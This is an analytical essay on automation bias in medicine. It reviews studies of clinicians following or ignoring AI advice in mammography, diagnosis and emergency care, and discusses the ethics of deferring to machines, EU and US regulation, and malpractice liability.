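The radiologists would have to know these error rates, and the wording could affect the result. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified images with the help of an AI. When its advice was misleading, they made errors 13 per cent of the time if they had read that it was 20 per cent wrong, 20 per cent if they had read that it was 80 per cent correct, and 29 per cent if they had no information. The first two groups had the same information, so a single sentence about accuracy is not enough to determine what people believe about a tool. It would be safer to ask the radiologists to estimate the tool's accuracy after some practice cases.

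Asking for a first reading can make people more careful, so a second group would have to see the label straight away. Only the eye-tracker would show whether that group examined the nodule. Without this second group, the experiment could measure how often people discount evidence they have noticed, but not how often they overlook evidence.

Getting enough participants is a harder problem. Manzey and colleagues asked each student about one wrong diagnosis and found one clear case of discounting among 88 students. At that rate, 50 cases would take 4,400 participants. Questioning radiologists after many scans would require fewer participants, but the radiologists would soon learn to memorise margins. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023) used a computational model of an air-traffic task to examine how far people treated an aid as an adviser and how far it triggered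 their responses more directly. A similar model might show whether radiologists weigh a label or just react to it, without interrupting them to ask.

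## Do clinicians follow wrong advice more than a sensible user would?

Wrong advice usually makes clinicians less accurate, but this alone does not show that they are biased. A rational user with the same information would also sometimes follow a good tool's wrong advice. Few researchers have designed experiments to compare clinicians with such a user, though published figures sometimes allow a rough comparison.

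A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues gave the often-quoted estimate that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. The increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone would get 40 per cent of some cases wrong, wrong advice would bring this to about 50 per cent. The estimate excludes any improvement in the same clinicians' decisions when the advice is right.

### Mammograms that the computer left unmarked

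Early software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) marked suspicious areas and left the reader to decide what they were. In a British trial of one such program, the marks did not significantly change the accuracy of 50 readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what readers did when the program failed.

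The researchers gave 20 readers from the trial a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The program had missed 20 of these cancers. It put no marks on nine and marked only the wrong places on the other 11. The readers recalled surprisingly few of the missed cancers for further tests, so the researchers showed the same films to 19 other readers without the program's marks.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct decisions without the program | Correct decisions with the program |
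|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 9 | 46% | 21% |
| Harmless, marked | 12 | 87% | 92% |
| Harmless, unmarked | 18 | 88% | 94% |

Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Of the remaining unmarked cancers, the study's readers caught 54 per cent without the program and 33 per cent with it.

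Part of this gap may come from differences between the two groups of readers, because the researchers added the second group afterwards and could not assign readers at random. The readers with the program also caught fewer of the correctly marked cancers, though this difference was not significant, and cleared more of the harmless cases, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers and had the same effect on unmarked cancers, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers.

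Readers may also have been reasonable to find an unmarked film reassuring. Each set of cases in the earlier trial had one or two cancers and six to 11 harmless cases among those left unmarked, so cancers made up between a twelfth and a quarter of the unmarked cases. In the new set they made up a third, and the researchers had tried to disguise how much worse the program was performing. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire about this, and four of them thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

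Alberdi and colleagues accept that using missing marks in this way could be rational, especially when a program marks so many harmless areas that the absence of marks is more informative than their presence. But the trial told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. A reader who did so and then used a missing mark to settle her doubts about a faint shadow may have acted sensibly, but stopping the search early would be harder to justify. The researchers thought both might have happened.

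Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports a more recent eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without it to 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This is better evidence that the software caused the misses and that readers searched less, but the sample was small and the researchers had again chosen an unusually large number of cases that the AI got wrong.

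### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

The best-known experiment on wrong advice in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

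| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms these radiologists would have rated correctly without suggestions. The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists comes from comparing different mammograms, and it combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. That benefit was probably large, because radiologists with five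 months' experience did about as well as those with nearly 11 years when the suggestions were right.

The opening run of ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists good reason to trust the AI. Someone who began by considering every level of accuracy equally likely should then expect the next suggestion to be right with a probability of 11/12, or 92 per cent. Only 70 per cent of the remaining suggestions were right. The inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. Anyone who really believed this should usually have followed the AI.

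The inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists might have scored higher by copying every AI suggestion. If the percentages in the table apply to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 25 correctly, the moderately experienced about 26 and the very experienced between 28 and 29. The AI's suggestions were right for 28. The two less experienced groups accepted a lot of wrong advice, but they also lost five or six correct ratings each by not following correct advice.

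The most experienced radiologists may have been less justified in following the wrong suggestions. If they could have rated 80 per cent of the 12 mammograms correctly alone, the suggestions led each of them to misrate about four more, and people with that much skill should perhaps have noticed more of the errors. If they could have rated only 50 per cent correctly, the suggestions barely reduced their accuracy.

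Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. They may have been too easily swayed by alarming advice, or they may have been sensibly cautious, since a novice who can't decide between two ratings has some reason to choose the one that leads to further tests.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of wrong advice from a language model, conducted with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half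 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

The doctors with unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose recommendations contained errors. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 per cent.

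The paper attributes the loss to automation bias, but even an ideal user would do worse with three wrong recommendations than with three right ones, unless she could spot every error. The trial had no group without recommendations, so it does not show whether the doctors did worse with wrong advice than they would have with none.

The averages also don't show how often the doctors reached the right answer despite the errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the doctors who received errors must have given the correct leading diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the other three cases. On this estimate, the errors meaningfully reduced accuracy but usually did not lead to a wrong diagnosis.

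Another experiment did have a baseline of accuracy without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, apparently the dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested in 2025. Correct advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, and wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. The tenfold increase is presumably in the odds, since a probability above 10 per cent cannot rise tenfold. If so, someone who would be right half the time alone would be right 91 per cent of the time with correct advice. People who are uncertain and give the AI's advice some weight will show both effects, whether or not they give it the right amount.

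Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Physicians may well give advice too much weight, but this result gives no reason to think they do so more when the advice comes from a computer.

### When following the advice helped

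The same willingness to change one's mind looks much better when the advice is good. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American physicians a heart tracing and a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's risk and treatment. After each answer, they either read advice from GPT-4 or questioned the model, and could then change their answer.

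Half of the physicians saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, because the researchers also wanted to know whether the advice would worsen demographic bias. They found no sign that it did. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent among physicians who saw the man and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw the woman.

Many of the gains came on the first question. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12 per cent of the physicians chose this at first, while 62 per cent wanted to arrange a stress test within two or three days. No group answered twice without advice, so some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second look anyway. GPT-4 also had the advantage of a written summary that described a subtle abnormality in the tracing, although the researchers doubted that this explained the improvement.

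By May 2024, ChatGPT no longer answered consistently and sometimes recommended the stress test. That recommendation would have supported the mistake most of the physicians had already made. Even if they had been just as willing to follow the model, for the same reasons, an experimenter would have recorded harm instead of improvement.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a much worse tool. The study tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant assessed three examinations, chosen at random from 21. They first judged the images without AI help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and later saw its diagnosis and how confident it was, as a percentage.

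The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. A program that always answered "normal" would have scored the same, because 12 examinations showed no abnormality. The AI's feedback improved participants' accuracy except when the AI was wrong. Among students, it also did not improve accuracy on examinations that showed an abnormality.

Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, although the researchers did not tell them the correct diagnoses. They may have noticed that the AI disagreed with them on obvious cases or that its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image. They were right to trust such a poor tool less. Rainey and colleagues also repeatedly asked participants whether the AI had changed their minds, which may have made them think about its advice more carefully than they would at work.

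### Useful advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians also lose accuracy when they don't use good advice. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 American physicians worked on cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. They were allowed conventional resources, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or any resource they liked, depending on the condition. They did better in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not, even though some of them did not use it. The difference between physicians who used AI and those who did not was even larger. Physicians chose whether to use AI, so that difference may partly reflect differences between the physicians themselves, but some of those who worked without it would probably have done better with it.

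The trial in which doctors gained little from access to ChatGPT, although it was more accurate than they were, is more ambiguous. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) suggested, but did not test, that the doctors might have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. Dismissing correct suggestions would be under-reliance, but a doctor whose poor prompt produced a poor answer had no good advice to follow.

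A study in Kenya also suggests that clinicians can be slow to use a helpful tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed 106 clinicians, some of whom had a tool based on a language model, across 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics. The tool's effect grew after the clinics began actively encouraging its use.

Clinicians with the tool also seemed to learn from it how to avoid "red" outputs, its most serious warnings. The share of their visits that triggered one on the first check fell from 45 per cent at the start to 35 per cent. Safety reports contained no cases of the advice actively causing harm, but they would miss any harm that nobody noticed. Patients of clinicians with the tool were slightly less likely to say later that they were not feeling better (3.8 per cent against 4.3), but the difference was not significant.

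*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) studied SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, for four weeks in a hospital emergency department. According to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, the study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68 to 30 per cent over the study.

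The odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28 per cent with each extra hour at work. At that rate, a doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21 per cent chance four hours later. This decline may have occurred because opening the tool was extra work, although people often expect tired clinicians to rely on software more. They might do so with an alert that appears unasked, since dismissing it takes effort.

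These doctors may not have under-relied on the tool. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were not significantly faster with the tool. A doctor can learn nothing new from an appropriate output. The doctors were also much more likely to use the tool for radiology consultations, so they may have opened it where they expected it to help and skipped it elsewhere to save time.

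### What happens in practice

The largest trial in this area is reassuring about AI's overall effect on breast screening. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists, and Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Sánchez reports that screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

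The AI group had 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, but the result makes it unlikely that AI caused many extra missed cancers.

The radiologists presumably made some mistakes by following the AI, and these results include that harm but don't show how large it was. Suppose the AI missed 10 per cent of cancers and, as in the eye-tracking experiment, radiologists' detection of those cancers fell by 32 percentage points. This would reduce overall detection by 3.2 points. If the AI raised detection of the other cancers by 11 points, the net gain would be 6.7 points, as the trial found. A programme can therefore benefit from AI even if its radiologists rely on it too much.

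*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a machine's false atrial-fibrillation readings of heart tracings. Such figures from real care are rare. To judge whether a quarter is too many, one would also need to know how often the same clinicians overruled correct readings. If they had rejected more readings, they might have treated fewer patients unnecessarily but missed more who had the condition.

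Relying on a tool may also weaken clinicians' own skills over time. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before AI became routine, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it in the three months after. Sánchez warns that changes in the patients or the season could explain the fall. But if using AI does weaken skills, a sensible user would sometimes work without it, even on cases where it would probably help.

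### Why planted errors cannot give the rate of bias

Researchers plant errors because real ones are too rare to study easily. The frequency with which a tool makes a clinician abandon a correct answer is

*w* × *r* × *s*,

where *w* is the chance that the tool is wrong, *r* is the chance that the clinician would have been right alone in such a case, and *s* is the chance that she then gives up her correct answer. An experimenter who plants errors chooses *w*. If *r* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.5, a tool that is wrong 30 per cent of the time leads to harmful changes in 9 per cent of all cases. A tool that is wrong 3 per cent of the time leads to them in 0.9 per cent.

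A hospital can't just scale the experimental result down in this way, because *s* may depend on *w*. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that people are more prone to automation bias when a system is highly accurate. If *s* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when errors become rare, the frequency in the second example is 1.4 per cent instead of 0.9. Participants who meet many planted errors may also become suspicious and resist more of them than they would at work.

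Results also depend on whether the errors are real or planted. Alberdi's readers saw cancers that a real program had missed, and readers without the program found fewer than half of the unmarked ones. A planted error can occur in a case that most clinicians would find easy, which makes *r* higher. It may also be less plausible than a real error, and so easier to reject.

Half of the cases in Alberdi's experiment were cancers, whereas the Swedish trial found about eight cancers per 1,000 women, including those detected between screenings. Alberdi and colleagues cite evidence that the frequency of disease affects how radiologists judge images, and that radiologists' accuracy in tests correlates only weakly with their accuracy in clinical work. Comparing readers with and without the program is still useful because both groups saw the same films, but the difference between them may not be the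 same size in a clinic.

Tools in clinical use are not always more accurate than experimental ones. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it detected only 33 per cent of sepsis cases and that only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 6.6 per cent of the stays involved sepsis, and that without an alert the chance of sepsis was still about 5.4 per cent. The absence of an alert was therefore almost no reason for reassurance, though a doctor could hardly have discovered this from her own patients.

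Even an accurate estimate of *w* × *r* × *s* would measure harm rather than bias. If a user can't recognise the errors of a tool that is more accurate than she is, she is right to follow it every time, yet her *s* is 1, the highest possible value. If an experimenter secretly makes the tool worse, the best policy changes, but participants can respond only to what they know.

### Data for a rational benchmark

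The published totals from the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues are enough to indicate that participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Participants gained ten points for accepting a correct recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, and lost ten for either kind of error. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations, but 66 per cent of their decisions were right, compared with 48 per cent if they had accepted every recommendation and 52 per cent if they had rejected every one.

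Signal-detection theory separates this ability from a person's general readiness to accept advice. On its simplest assumptions, and treating all the participants as one person, someone with the same ability and the best possible readiness to accept advice would have accepted about 46 per cent of the recommendations and decided correctly 69 per cent of the time. The participants accepted 66 per cent. By this rough standard they accepted too much advice, but correcting that would have improved their results by only about three percentage points. They had much more to gain from recognising errors better than from becoming more sceptical.

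Even this comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because they had to learn from feedback what the ideal user already knows, that the AI is wrong slightly more often than it is right, and their series began with four correct recommendations. Without the participants' initial diagnoses, we also can't calculate how much weight each of them should have given their own opinion.

A hospital could build a better benchmark by recording clinicians' answers and confidence while the tool makes errors at its usual rate. It would also have to weigh missed cancers against unnecessary tests and find out whether patients cleared by both the clinician and the tool had cancer. Doctors don't normally biopsy a nodule that everyone considers harmless, so these missed cancers may take years to appear. A benchmark based only on biopsied patients would make agreement between clinician and tool look safer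 than it is.

Randomly withholding the tool's output for some patients would show what clinicians do without it, but in breast screening this would take a great many patients. At the cancer rates in the Swedish trial, a study of 106,000 women with a tool that missed 10 per cent of cancers would include about 80 cancers that the tool missed, about 40 with its output shown and 40 with it hidden. That would probably be enough to detect a fall as large as the one in the eye-tracking experiment, from 71 to 39 per cent. A fall of ten percentage points would be indistinguishable from chance.

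## Must professionals judge for themselves when a machine is more accurate?

A radiologist may follow a tool's label even after concluding from the evidence that the label is wrong. If the tool is more accurate than she is, this might benefit her patients. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski and colleagues argue that it would still be wrong, because it undermines her autonomy and breaches a duty to the people her decisions affect. Their argument is against strong automation bias, not all deference to machines.

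### Acting against one's own belief

On one common philosophical account, a person governs herself when she acts on beliefs and values that are her own and consistent with each other. Nobody's beliefs are perfectly consistent, so the philosopher John Christman requires only that people not act on beliefs they could easily recognise as incompatible.

The radiologist in the confident case seems to fail even this modest requirement. She judges that the nodule is probably not benign, so she should investigate it. Instead, she sends the patient home because she believes the system has more authority on the question than she does. Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that her action is not autonomous because it conflicts with her own belief about the nodule.

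But her beliefs may be compatible. She can think that the warning signs point to cancer and also that the tool is right more often than she is, even about nodules with those signs. If so, she should change her mind about the nodule, and she then acts on her own belief when she follows the tool. Similarly, a pilot in cloud can feel certain that the aircraft is level while the instruments show a turn. Pilots learn that they have to trust the instruments, and nobody thinks they stop governing themselves when they do.

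The argument therefore applies only to a radiologist who has taken the tool's record into account and still believes the nodule is cancer. Jovchevski and colleagues admit that it does not cover someone who is unsure and trusts the system more than herself.

### Trust that does not respond to errors

Jovchevski and colleagues make another argument about unsure clinicians, based on Gerald Dworkin's view that autonomy includes the ability to examine one's motives critically and change them. They extend this view to beliefs. A doctor comes to trust a tool by seeing it give correct answers, so wrong answers should reduce her trust. If they never do, she may have lost the ability to revise her beliefs about the tool. One error proves little, but they do not say how many errors it takes before unchanged trust becomes suspicious.

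Suppose a radiologist thinks her tool's accuracy is equally likely to be 95 per cent or 80 per cent. She then checks its answers against the true diagnoses for 20 nodules. If the tool got one wrong, the chance that its accuracy is 95 per cent rises to 87 per cent, so she has no reason to trust it less. If it got four wrong, that chance falls to 6 per cent. Someone who trusted the tool equally in both cases would not be responding to the evidence.

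Few radiologists receive evidence this clear, because they seldom find out what happened to the patients they cleared. A doctor whose trust never changes may not have been told about the errors. The argument applies only if she knew about them, and even then she may just have lost track of how many there were.

### Losing one's standing

Jovchevski and colleagues think the strongest argument is about how a clinician sees herself. On some theories, an autonomous person must have consistent beliefs, be able to revise them, and see herself as having the authority to decide. A doctor who defers to a machine despite contrary evidence may no longer see herself that way.

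They blame the workplace for much of this. People tend to regard computers as objective. In a 1998 experiment by Jaap Dijkstra and colleagues, 84 students read identical reasoning and rated it more objective and rational when they thought an expert system had produced it. Hospitals may require doctors to justify each departure from a system's advice, or hold departures against them in audits and performance reviews. Doctors who seldom make the judgement themselves get less practice and lose confidence, while the system's successes give them more reason to rely on it.

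This is a believable account of how a capable doctor could stop thinking that her opinion counts, but deferring to a tool doesn't prove that she has. A radiologist who studies a tool's record and decides to follow it on small solid nodules has used her authority and can change her policy later, whereas a colleague who follows it because disagreeing would feel presumptuous may have lost hers. To tell them apart, one would have to ask what would make each of them override the tool.

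Jovchevski and colleagues use institutional pressure here to explain what is wrong with automation bias, although they say elsewhere that deference caused by such pressure is not automation bias. Their argument works better as a criticism of hospitals that discourage disagreement, and it would apply to those hospitals even if their doctors did not trust the software.

### What a clinician owes the patient

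A separate argument concerns the patient. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that people who make high-stakes decisions about others must be able to justify them with reasons that bear on the particular case. A radiologist who defers can say only that she saw evidence against the label but trusted the system because it is usually right. They consider this not enough by itself, because a human is kept involved so that someone will treat the system's recommendation as open to question. She may still follow it, but only after thinking critically about the decision and making it her own.

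They go further and suggest that an error by a human who defers to a machine is morally worse than the same error by a machine with explicit authority to decide. One reason to agree is that a patient whose doctor defers probably believes that a person has judged the case.

"The system is usually right" may or may not be a good justification, depending on what the radiologist knows. If she knows only that the system is right on 90 per cent of all scans, she has little to say to a patient with an unusual nodule. She has a reason to think the nodule is harmless if she also knows that biopsies proved the system right nine times out of ten when it disagreed with experienced radiologists who suspected cancer in similar nodules.

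A machine's good track record does less to justify a treatment, because it leaves out how much the patient minds the risks, such as bleeding from a blood thinner. Pozzi and colleagues think that being answerable to patients means being able to reconstruct the reasons for a treatment, and that doctors can't be held accountable without this ability.

### The patient's interest in the better decision

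One objection is that doctors have professional independence for their patients' benefit. In an earlier example, a radiologist's overrides reduced the number of correct labels from 900 to 860 in 1,000 scans. Forty more patients received a wrong label so that she could act on her own judgement, which would be hard to justify to any of them. Similarly, a surgeon who prefers an operation with worse results can't defend it by saying that the choice was her own.

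This seems decisive against the arguments from autonomy, at least as a guide to what a doctor should do. She may lose something valuable when she defers, and a hospital should care about that, but her patients' health should not suffer so that she can keep it.

It does not refute the argument from duty, because that duty is to the patient. But a patient could release the radiologist from it. Suppose a hospital has good evidence that its software outperforms its radiologists when they disagree, tells patients so, and lets them choose whether the software or the radiologist decides in those cases. Patients who choose the software have no complaint if the radiologist defers to it. Others might accept slightly lower accuracy to have a person decide, and that would be reasonable too.

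Some guidelines would not leave this to the patient. Pozzi and colleagues quote the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, which requires a human to make the final decision in matters affecting someone's life, quality of life or reputation, if time and circumstances permit. Read strictly, this rule would deny the first group of patients what they asked for, unless the patient counts as the human who decides.

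### From lethal weapons to diagnosis

Jovchevski and colleagues take their argument about duty from the debate over autonomous weapons. Writers such as Christof Heyns and Robert Sparrow object that these weapons violate human dignity. They argue that anyone who kills, even in war, must recognise the worth of the life they are taking, and that a machine cannot do this. A human who merely approves the machine's choices doesn't do it either. Pozzi and colleagues note that the phrase "meaningful human control", now common in medical ethics, comes from the same debate.

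Diagnosis differs from killing in two relevant ways. First, a patient has come for help, and respecting her surely includes giving her the most accurate diagnosis available, whereas the target of a weapon gains nothing from being correctly identified. Second, whether to kill someone is a moral question, but whether a nodule is cancerous is a factual one, so software may be very good at answering it even if it can't appreciate the value of a life.

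The comparison is more convincing for medical decisions that set one person's interests against another's or override a patient's wishes. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, software might predict their chances of survival better than any doctor. But the prediction would not settle whether one patient's slightly better chance of survival should outweigh, say, the other's longer wait. The patient who does not get the bed can reasonably expect that someone has considered this question and can explain the answer.

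Many clinical decisions contain both kinds of question. A radiologist could defer to the tool on how likely a nodule is to be cancerous and still decide for herself, with the patient, whether that chance is high enough to justify a biopsy.

### Deference and compliance

These arguments are about people who follow a system because they trust it more than their own judgment, but people also comply with systems they do not believe. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a clinician would still follow the tool if nobody would question her for overriding it. The radiologists in the doubtful and confident cases would, but the one in the pressured case would not.

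American doctors face this kind of pressure from NarxCare, a monitoring system that uses patients' prescription records to score their risk of misusing drugs such as opioids. The system can also get doctors flagged as "overprescribers".

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient with a high score is in severe pain and needs an opioid. If she prescribes it and the patient misuses it, the record will show that she ignored a warning. If she refuses, the patient goes home in pain, and the record probably won't show that the score was misleading. She has a reason to follow the score even if she doesn't trust it, so teaching her about its accuracy would not solve the problem.

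Judges have similar incentives because they can point to a low risk score if a defendant they released commits a crime. This is why many respondents in the survey of Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment software even though they doubted it. The survey measured preferences, so it does not show how many rulings the scores changed.

People may also follow a system when its output matches what they were already inclined to believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who published three experiments on this in 2023, call it selective adherence. In their first experiment, Dutch participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more than the expert.

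The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

Both groups of participants were members of the public. When the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. A scandal had broken shortly before over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, and the researchers suggested that this had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Selective adherence may instead be less common among people who make such decisions for a living.

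These experiments compared an algorithm with an expert, so they could not detect excessive deference to both. The second experiment is still a problem for the view that human judgement protects the people affected. Participants treated the minority teacher worse when they used their discretion. If they had accepted every prediction, or rejected every one, the teacher's ethnicity could not have influenced how they responded to the advice.

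### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely automatically on a system's output, and disregard or override that output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

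These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and according to the law firm Cooley it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to HaystackID, a legal-technology company, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is meant to give companies access to the technical standards they need before the requirements take effect.

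Article 14 does not forbid deference. A radiologist who considers the tendency to over-rely on software and still follows the tool has used the awareness that the law is meant to enable. The article also does little to protect doctors from pressure to follow the tool. If a hospital demands a written justification for every override, its doctors can still override the tool, at least formally.

In the United States, a 2016 statute exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, so a tool that classifies nodules on scans is a device even if clinicians can review the basis for its classifications.

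The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in its 2022 guidance on this exemption that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. It therefore treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. In January 2026 it relaxed this position, and it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions.

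Under the American rules, clinicians' ability to check software matters more when the FDA has not reviewed it. The rules don't specify when a doctor should follow the software's advice. If a patient is harmed after she follows or rejects it, a court may have to decide whether she acted reasonably.

### When following the tool is legally safer

Doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose malpractice suits, according to a 2025 study in *NEJM AI* led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University (Bettelheim, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, November 2026).

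More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in imagined lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain-bleed case, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 per cent when the AI had found it. In the lung-cancer case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

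When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks that without this information, people tend to assume that AI is always right.

The headline is broader than the finding, because in both cases the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm has also disagreed with the AI, but she has harmed nobody and is unlikely to be sued. However, she can't be sure at the time that the alarm is false. If the AI flags a bleed that she thinks is not there, ordering another scan protects her at very little risk to herself, while the patient bears the inconvenience and someone has to pay. Bernstein worries that this will encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order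 tests to protect themselves.

Two other experiments are about treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), American adults were told about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and added German adults and doctors. German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide a case, so doctors' views matter more there.

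| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

When the AI recommended the standard dose, every group thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings, presumably because giving standard care protected a doctor who rejected the advice.

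Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the AI's effect more clearly. Among Americans in 2020, the AI's agreement raised ratings by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, but in 2023 it raised them by only 0.42. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as AI became more common. This result points the other way, although the two samples may have differed. Among German doctors, the AI's agreement raised ratings by 0.76 points for a nonstandard dose but only 0.24 for a standard one, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have been more willing to excuse an unusual treatment if software had recommended it.

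Rating whether a decision was reasonable is different from reaching a verdict, and real jurors hear experts from both sides. Tacconelli and colleagues also used a single story, and their doctors came from four academic hospitals. But doctors and hospitals have to guess what a court would think, and these results suggest that rejecting an AI's standard recommendation is the riskier choice if the patient comes to harm.

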